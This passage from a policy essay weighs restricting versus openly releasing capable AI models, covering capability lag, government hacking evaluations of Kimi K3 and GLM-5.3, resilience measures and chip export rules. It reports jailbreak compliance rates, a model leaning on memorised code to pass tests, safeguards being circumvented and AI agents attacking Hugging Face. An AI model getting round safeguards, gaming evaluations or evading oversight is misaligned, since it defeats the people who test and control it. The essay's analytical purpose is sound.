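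Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months. If a training run costs $100 million today, the central estimate implies that a developer could match the result for about $4.4 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. At the ends of the interval, the cost would be about $0.7 million or $17 million. A university department might be able to afford $0.7 million but not $17 million, so the uncertainty greatly affects how many organisations could eventually train such a model.

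Judging by recent models, followers may need even less computing power to catch up than the faster rate implies. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's general capability index, close to GPT-5's 150.0, less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computing power. This is only one pair of models, the estimate for GPT-5 is very uncertain, and a follower can save effort by using published methods or a leader's outputs. But those methods and outputs also spread, so a government should account for them when estimating how long a restriction will last.

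Models are also getting cheaper to use. Gomes cites estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

The leading developers are also improving their models quickly. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success to break through the British AI Security Institute's hardened practice network, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed about a third of the time and 40% of the money. Belfield expected in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 might use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's, in a data centre that drew as much electricity as a city of a million people. If he is right, few organisations could pay for such a run, and the number of developers at the frontier could shrink while the number able to reproduce last year's models grows.

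Chip controls may therefore keep a rival state from leading, because the leader has to keep buying more chips. They are less suited to stopping a terrorist group from obtaining one particular dangerous skill, because the skill gets cheaper every year. They could become less effective against both dangers if developers no longer needed large, visible data centres. In 2022 a company called Together trained a small model on chips connected by slow internet links, an early sign that this might be possible, though it is a long way from training a frontier model.

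### The capability lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI found that the lag on its general index had averaged four months since January 2026. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

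AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer attacks against practice networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap had narrowed. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

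| Measure | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on practice networks | Up to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

AISI warns that its results do not apply to other capabilities. They are not a basis for predicting when an open-weight model will match the best closed models at virology, for example. AISI also says the results cannot be used to predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the big advances in hacking that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

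The general figure is uncertain too. Epoch's 8-point gap is smaller than the uncertainty in some individual scores. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6, with an interval of 148.4 to 159.3. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's figure, the true lag would be closer to eight months. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose errors can make the models look worse than they are.

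### The test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model must turn each flaw into a working attack, and it gets credit for each stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The difference was greatest at the most serious stage, running the attacker's own code on the target. The leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while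 Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

The second test was The Last Ones, the practice network whose full attack takes 32 steps. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. As in the earlier tests on this network, nobody was defending it, and its builders had left a route open. The evaluators ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures the most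 each model can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

The test was useful for warning defenders, but neither government could make Moonshot withhold the model. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the company later released the weights under a custom licence.

Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as Mythos Preview's 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Mythos Preview had appeared in April, so the lag on this measure was only about four months. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in making open ones look dangerous, but its findings have some independent support. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed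 three of 13 attack scenarios, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

Irregular also found that such scores may partly reflect memory rather than skill. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software, and remembering the code from training helped it in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. A model that recognises the original code can spot the change without much skill, and would do worse on software it had never seen. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so this may not affect the lag much.

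### How much delay is enough

Restriction can succeed without stopping the spread forever, if it lasts until people have defences ready. The lag already gives them some time, often called an adaptation buffer. Let $D$ be the number of months the defences take, $L$ the lag and $R$ the extra months that a restriction adds. If work on the defences starts when the closed model appears, the number of months in which people are exposed is

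$$E=D-(L+R)$$

or zero if the result is negative. With defences that take twelve months, a lag of four and a restriction that adds three, people are exposed for five months. Without the restriction, they would be exposed for eight. The restriction has helped, but anyone who promised that it would keep people safe would be wrong.

The same three-month delay would close the gap if the defences took only six months. If they took five years, as they might for a new disease, the delay would make little difference, because people would still be exposed for 53 months. In software, where companies can fix many flaws within months, even a short delay can be valuable. For biological weapons, a restriction might have to last for years, and there is no good measure of the lag it would extend.

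A restriction can also delay the defenders. If it kept them from using the model, and their work took fifteen months instead of twelve, people would be exposed for eight months, the same as with no restriction. The formula does not apply to loss of control at the leading company, because that danger begins before anyone else has the model.

### Whether restriction moves the danger elsewhere

Gomes's warning that restriction drives people to unmonitored suppliers also challenges the fourth premise. Besides the smuggling, he cites DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company produced despite American restrictions on chips. The restrictions did not prevent capable models from appearing, as he says, but the fourth premise requires only delay, and R1 is not evidence of how much sooner DeepSeek would have succeeded with unlimited chips. The measured lag does not settle this either, because it is the gap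 between open and closed models, and other causes, such as smaller budgets, could account for part of it.

A restriction may delay a capability but also displace it to somewhere worse. In the earlier example, the restriction shortens the exposed period from eight months to five. It would still do more harm than good if displacement raised the monthly risk during those five months by more than 60%, since $5\times1.6=8$. If defences take five years, the exposed period falls only from 56 months to 53, and an increase of about 6% would cancel the benefit. Displacement is therefore a stronger objection when defences are slow.

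Oversight is not always weaker abroad. In October, Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from the training of its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without this precaution. Nobody had independently verified the result, and the safer version was still better at hacking than its predecessor. But Moonshot said it did not want its open releases to advance the state of the art in hacking, and China's government had just proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. By contrast, GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks.

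Gomes thinks that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users where someone can supervise them. That would probably work for universities and small companies that want a capable model and have nothing to hide. He concedes that people set on avoiding supervision, whom restrictions on misuse aim to stop, would still go elsewhere.

Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting how states use AI when nobody can limit who has it. Their precedents include a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to use hacking to steal intellectual property, and a Cold War agreement that barred American and Soviet ships from dangerous manoeuvres near each other. Such promises may be easier to obtain than limits on the technology. The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that he knew of no case of major powers agreeing to limit a technology that they considered vital to their security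 and that had no military substitute. However, promises between governments do not bind criminals who have downloaded a model's weights.

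## The costs of restriction and the case for resilience

The last premise of the argument for restriction is that slowing the spread of powerful models does more good than harm and is better than the alternatives. Most of the harm falls on people who would never misuse a model, such as security teams, researchers and citizens of countries without a frontier developer. As an alternative, critics of restriction propose accepting that dangerous capabilities will spread and working to make society harder to hurt.

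### Power for a few companies and the state that licenses them

If only a few companies are allowed to hold the most capable models, they face less competition, and whoever licenses those companies gains power over them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a joint letter of 24 July with well over a hundred signatories, from Nvidia and Meta to small start-ups. It argues that open models keep prices down because many firms can host and adapt the same model, and that customers who run a model themselves can't get locked into one supplier.

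Concentration can also make people less safe, because products that rely on one model share its flaws. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, critics of extinction probabilities, make this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Their example is the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows computers in the 2000s.

The American government has already begun to use this kind of power. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) describes a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in which officials approved access "customer by customer". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that he did not want to work this way in the long term. Officials with a veto over customers could use it against a critical newspaper as easily as against a suspected hacker, which is not to say that they did so in the preview.

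Supporters of restriction can reply that the cost of training concentrates the industry anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. A ban on publishing weights would still reduce the number of companies able to offer such a model, though not the number able to train one, and the letter's signatories want to protect competition among the companies that offer them. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make arbitrary licensing decisions less likely but would not affect prices.

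### Defenders and researchers without access

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the team then finished the job using GLM-5.2 from China, whose published weights let Hugging Face run the model itself. A victim's question about what a piece of malicious code does looks much like an attacker's, and applying to a vetting programme is impractical during a break-in.

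A closed model that answered the questions would have served Hugging Face just as well, so the case is stronger evidence against clumsy safeguards than against keeping weights private. But supporters of restriction offer defenders vetted access to a hosted model instead of the weights, and here that access was not ready when Hugging Face needed it.

Access to AI seems valuable for defence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security saved more than $2 million per breach on average, though such organisations may also be better run in other ways. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers knew about, in time for the developers to fix it. Google did this with its own system, so defenders don't always need open weights. Poorly funded organisations with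 old equipment may gain little from open or closed models because they have nobody to run them.

In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that defenders should have an advantage over criminals who use dangerous models. He writes that both sides having the same model "is not the good scenario", though it is better than the criminal having the superior one. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about equal access, at least in software. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

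Equal access to a model may be enough for a company that can repair its own code within days. But a hospital that has to wait for a manufacturer's update needs a head start, which releasing the model to everyone at once cannot provide.

Restriction also makes research harder for people outside the companies. In 2024, the NTIA listed wider participation in research among the benefits of open weights, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their staff will have the deep access that safety research needs. Companies can invite outsiders in, as OpenAI did with METR after the July intrusion, but the companies then have a say in what the outsiders examine. Older open models are a partial substitute, since researchers can study many questions about how models work without the strongest one.

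### Countries that depend on someone else's model

A country without a frontier developer can lose access to frontier models overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, and Europe did so despite its alliance with the United States. Restrictions on AI could likewise encourage other states to develop their own models.

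Woodward and Rogoyski judge that no state apart from the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. But a government can run an open-weight model on computers it controls, at a cost they put at between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Several countries have gone further and built national models on Chinese ones. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch in March and partly government-funded, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen.

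China could withdraw this fallback too. On 16 October its government proposed licences for exporting advanced AI technology. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists thresholds including $10^{26}$ training operations and two trillion parameters. Kimi K3 exceeds the second. Foreigners could still use Chinese models as a hosted service. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* adds that widely adopted open-weight models would get "automatic licensing", a quick approval that Beijing could later narrow or withdraw. Companies already have to register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) sees the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open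 models.

Neither government can take back weights that a country has already downloaded, which makes published models dependable as well as dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise keeping copies and the computers to run them. They also propose negotiating guaranteed access to closed frontier models, and a producer that wanted its allies to accept restrictions would have good reason to offer such guarantees. But the example of GPS suggests that even close allies won't rely entirely on a promise.

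### When users turn to foreign models

Restricting models at home can also send customers abroad. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. By April 2026, Chinese developers' models were handling more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open weights would cede leadership in open models to other countries.

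Some of these models are less safe. In a 2025 test by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. The Manhattan Institute, which reports both results, also says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden weakness in a model.

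Most of the shift happened before the American government restricted any model, so restriction cannot have caused it. The Manhattan Institute blames low Chinese prices and irregular American releases. A ban on American open models would probably make things worse, but American companies have not competed even without one.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* suggests asking whether blocking one provider controls a capability or only determines which users have to get it elsewhere. This is a question about marginal risk, because an American ban mostly inconveniences Americans if a downloadable Chinese model already has the same capability.

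### Are weights protected speech?

American controls on encryption software also led to lawsuits over free speech. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online, but the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first. He sued. A federal judge ruled that code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges found the restrictions on publishing it unconstitutional, as SAN recounts. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but never did. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although Lawfare notes that other courts have often cited it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

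The digital-rights group EFF, which fought the encryption controls in court, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns. The comparison is weaker for weights than for source code. A programmer can read the source code of the encryption program Snuffle and learn how it works, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. SAN adds that courts have protected code only in narrow circumstances, when its expressive content outweighs its function.

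Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The limits on film censorship offer a model. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and prove there that the law did not protect the film. Export rules already include an exception for widely disseminated software, which an essay in the Harvard Law Review traces to the same constitutional values.

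These protections would slow a licensing agency down and require it to produce evidence, which seems reasonable for an agency with the power to stop publication. Bans on research, which the MIRI agreement would require, face a much harder constitutional problem because scientific papers are plainly speech.

### Do companies stress the danger to protect their market?

Critics of the leading AI companies suspect that warnings about AI serve the companies' commercial interests. Woodward and Rogoyski describe some announcements about dangerous models as possible "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", a term for frightening customers to gain a commercial advantage. They also cite a Google memo, leaked in 2023, that described frontier developers as having "no moat", or nothing to stop a competitor from overtaking them. A law against open models would remove some of those competitors.

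Some evidence supports the suspicion. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying in Washington about Chinese open-weight models in the week of the joint letter. The leading developers have also asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation. They present this as a security measure, and they may be right. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. If Moonshot did this, Anthropic lost a commercial advantage and a capability spread, so a company could sincerely object on both grounds.

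The companies are also divided. None of the leading closed-model developers signed the letter as first published. Google and OpenAI are signatories to a later version, but Anthropic is not.

Supporters of openness have money at stake too. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* partly attributes the exclusion of open models from a US government risk review to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and start-ups save money when they don't have to pay for closed ones.

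A company's commercial motive is a reason to check its claims, and some have been confirmed. Britain's AI Security Institute found in its own tests that frontier models can carry out long attacks on practice networks. Anthropic's estimate of how much of the spying campaign its model carried out has no comparable confirmation and deserves less weight. Exaggerating is also risky for a company, because a government that believes its warnings may restrict its products, as the American government did in June.

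### Building defences downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a similar approach, reducing the harm expected from a capability once it has spread to a given extent. The paper presented this as a complement to controlling the spread. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that, with few exceptions, nonproliferation worsens the risks in the long run.

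Advocates of resilience argue that as training gets cheaper, controls on models would have to become steadily more intrusive to keep working. A society that relied on these controls would lose its main defence if someone leaked a model's weights or an adversary trained its own model, and it might have few other defences because officials had focused on the models. They therefore argue for putting defences where an attack would land, for example in hospital networks and at the companies that make DNA to order.

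They divide resilience measures into four groups:

1. General strengthening of society, including protection for a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Groundwork for later defences, such as research on risks and technical expertise in government.
3. Measures that help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
4. Measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, including open model releases and competition among regulators.

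Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who fear extinction about the fourth group of measures. They concede that nonproliferation would look appealing, and possibly necessary, to anyone who expects superintelligence. They don't expect it, so they recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously while preparing to change course. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept much of this reasoning and still reach the opposite conclusion, because their forecast is different. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but this is another argument about motive and doesn't address whether the forecast is correct.

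The objection that nonproliferation is brittle is convincing against a government that relies on it alone, but much less so against one that secures model weights and also pays for better defences, unless securing weights crowds out spending on those defences.

Their treatment of biological weapons has a gap as well. They say that whatever works against existing bioterrorism will also work against bioterrorism with AI. But a defence designed for rare attempts can fail when attempts become common. Suppose that checks on materials stop 95% of attacks. With one attempt a year, the chance of a successful attack is 5%. If AI raised the number to twenty a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

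$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

The checks would be as good as before, and the danger nearly thirteen times as great.

In the 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "extraordinary" government measures need a stronger justification. A measure is extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on publishing dangerous weights would meet the first two criteria even if Congress passed it after long debate, and an executive order to the same effect would meet all three. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and they treat a few extra months as time for building defences.

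They also explain that governments have done so little to build resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a handful of companies almost alone. This admission weakens the case for replacing restriction with resilience, because even a clumsy restriction may protect more people than an excellent resilience programme that governments never carry out.

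### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes a similar position but gives delay a clearer role. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which gets more expensive to reach over time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, which gets cheaper. She asks readers to imagine the amount of uranium needed for a bomb falling every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

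She therefore treats the spread of such a capability as a matter of time and wants governments to make the most of the adaptation buffer before it. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases for a while. They can also forecast the capability and start work before any model has it. In the earlier formula for months of exposure, this adds a term $F$, the head start that a forecast gives:

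$$E=D-(F+L+R)$$

In the earlier example, the defences took twelve months, and people were exposed for five months even with a restriction. If a forecast led people to start the work five months sooner, that gap would close without any further restriction. The defences would also protect people if the weights leaked after the work was finished.

In 2025, Toner thought that companies' tests had already given enough warning about models that help novices make known pathogens, and that work on defences should begin.

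When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to worry at least as much about AI takeover as about terrorists, and to want a delay of only a year or two. She complains that they cite misuse as a "fig leaf" because it sounds more respectable, and so appear to be defending permanent, invasive controls that they don't want. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues, however, as wanting to prevent the spread indefinitely.

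### Resilience for software and for biology

Toner suggests many of the same kinds of measures as Narayanan and Kapoor. She presents hers as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

| Purpose | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Stop attacks | Pay people who report flaws; test schools, hospitals and power grids with AI | Screen orders for DNA; track dangerous materials |
| Notice attacks | Watch networks for intruders | Monitor for outbreaks |
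| Limit the damage | Plan how to restore services across the economy | Stockpile protective equipment; develop broad antivirals and faster vaccine production |

In software, these measures build on practices that already work. After the first internet worms, companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested more of their code automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Nobody responded by restricting access to computers. The transition was painful, and Narayanan and Kapoor recall that for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time and want public money spent on them. Such places often need staff and new equipment more than warnings.

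In biology, much of resilience means restricting materials rather than models. Screening DNA orders burdens far fewer people than limiting a general-purpose model, and it works whatever software the attacker used. However, benchtop DNA machines and sequences that evade detection weaken screening, so governments would also need measures that limit an outbreak, such as masks and antivirals. These would also help in a natural pandemic, so they are good value even if nobody attempts an attack.

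Preparation can also come too late. Toner gives the example of a new technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The lag would then be zero, and no restriction could lengthen it. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, she says, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even one threat might be too much if it moved faster than any response, as a disease could if it spread widely before doctors recognised it.

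She also does not expect adaptation to do much against loss of control. People have no experience of machines more capable than themselves, though they have long dealt with dangerous tools in the wrong hands. Fixing software flaws would still help to contain a system like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would help less against a system that could find new flaws faster than people fixed them, and distributing such a system widely so that everyone could defend themselves might give it more places to run.

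### Between open release and prohibition

Several proposals would let models spread in stages. *Beyond the Binary* recommends tiers of openness that depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A developer might give a model first to security teams and vetted researchers, then to the public as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if the earlier stages went well. This would give defenders the advantage Mowshowitz wants, but it would also give the first recipients a commercial advantage, so it matters how they are chosen. The customer-by-customer approvals for GPT-5.6 show how easily the choice can end up with a few officials.

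The Manhattan Institute proposes that American AI companies commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule in exchange for the antitrust exemption, which would let them legally cooperate on safety and against distillation. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. The models would also have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, which the institute admits leaves a narrow range.

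The range of workable delays is especially narrow for hacking. Chinese open models trail the best closed models by months, so an American model released a year late would attract few users. Evaluators and defenders would therefore have less than a year to finish their work. Defences against biological threats take longer, so a model with dangerous skills in biology might have to stay closed or have those skills removed before release. The bargain would also bind only companies that wanted the exemption.

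Start-ups have asked for rules that depend on a model's capabilities, who uses it and how they deploy it, with no penalty for publishing it. In a letter of 22 July described by Woodward and Rogoyski, the Little Tech Association accepted stricter requirements in government and critical infrastructure for models that a foreign adversary controls or operates remotely. It did not want those requirements to apply to an American firm running downloaded weights on its own computers, unless the foreign developer kept some control or access. Such rules would address foreign surveillance but would not cover a criminal who downloaded the same weights.

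Legislators could also make distributors pay for harm. Gomes proposes liability for companies that deploy modified models that cause damage, platforms that host models without verified safeguards, and suppliers of computing power that fail to check their customers. The risk of a lawsuit would give websites a reason to remove versions trained for attacks, without an official having to approve every release. But victims may struggle to prove which model an attacker used, and fear of lawsuits could lead websites to drop harmless models as well. Gomes concedes that liability does little about misuse outside commerce, where the person sharing the weights may be anonymous. Liability is also a weaker deterrent for the largest harms, because a company that could compensate a hospital for a cyberattack could not compensate a country for a pandemic.

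## What governments have restricted and the reasons they gave

Governments have tried few of these middle courses. Most of the restrictions they have adopted apply to chips, and the officials who wrote them usually cited a rival country's military strength. Some newer texts also mention terrorists, hackers or AI that escapes human control. A government can restrict chips to weaken another country's army without accepting that AI could kill everyone, so advocates of the restriction argument can't count every such measure as support for the whole argument.

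### Chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, issued the rule that most later ones build on. According to *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2023), from the American chipmakers' trade body, the rule was meant to limit the development and production in China of certain semiconductors and the equipment for making them. The rule also covered supercomputers, as shown by its full title in BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

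Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip was very fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips, which matters when thousands of chips train one model. Nvidia responded by selling China a version with slower connections. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the technical thresholds and added measures against evasion, as Shivam recounts.

BIS's two main reasons for its 2022 export controls were that China was using advanced computing to build weapons and speed up military decisions, and to abuse human rights, for instance through surveillance. BIS (2023) cited military modernisation and human rights violations again when it revised the controls on chipmaking equipment. Neither reason implies that AI is dangerous whoever uses it, and the controls did not limit how many chips American companies could buy.

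The 2023 rule covered chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. A Chinese developer that couldn't lawfully buy a chip could therefore apparently rent time on one abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, while companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

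### The first American rules about models

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 dealt with models as well as chips. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that people could use in many contexts. The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

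- making it much easier for people without expertise to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment

The first two examples are misuse and the third is loss of control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous requests. This was sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards. But the definition's minimum size left out many of the small biological design tools that also worry biosecurity researchers.

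The order required developers to tell the government about their training plans, their safety tests and how they protected the weights, but it did not stop anyone from training, selling or publishing a model. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

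Biden had also asked for advice on open-weight models. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that recommended collecting evidence first, replied in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting them or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. Supporters of openness often cite only the first half of that finding. The finding is also more than two years old, and the tests of hacking ability described earlier are the sort of evidence the agency said it lacked.

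The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, was the first American attempt to put export controls on model weights as a class. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with exceptions for companies from allied countries. It would also have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with easy access for close allies, limits for most other countries and denial for countries under an American arms embargo.

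The rule did not control published weights, because BIS judged that the benefits of letting people publish them outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because restricting them would achieve little when people could download a better model for free. The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

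BIS warned of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance. The rule addresses some of these dangers better than others. Requiring a licence for closed weights could help keep an American lead over China's military, but it would not stop a terrorist from downloading a published model with the same abilities. The threshold was also high. Epoch speculatively estimates that even GPT-5 fell below it, so its weights might not have needed a licence.

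The Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. After protests from industry and American allies, BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. BIS was objecting to the restriction's harmful effects, the subject of the fifth premise, and did not dispute that advanced AI could help someone build weapons. It promised a replacement but took eighteen months to issue one.

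### Duties on developers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates how developers behave but leaves them free to publish their models. It applies to models on the European market wherever the developer is based. The act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

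Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the act's paperwork. If their model poses systemic risk, they lose that exemption and have the same main duties as developers of closed models. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A developer can still publish the weights, provided it has dealt with the risks first.

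The act's preamble lists many dangers, including major accidents, the spread of false information, hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, failures to keep a model in line with human intentions, and easier access to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, concentrates on four: weapons of that kind, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European rules therefore give more weight to loss of control than any American chip rule does, but they address it through tests and risk assessments, not by limiting how many people hold a model.

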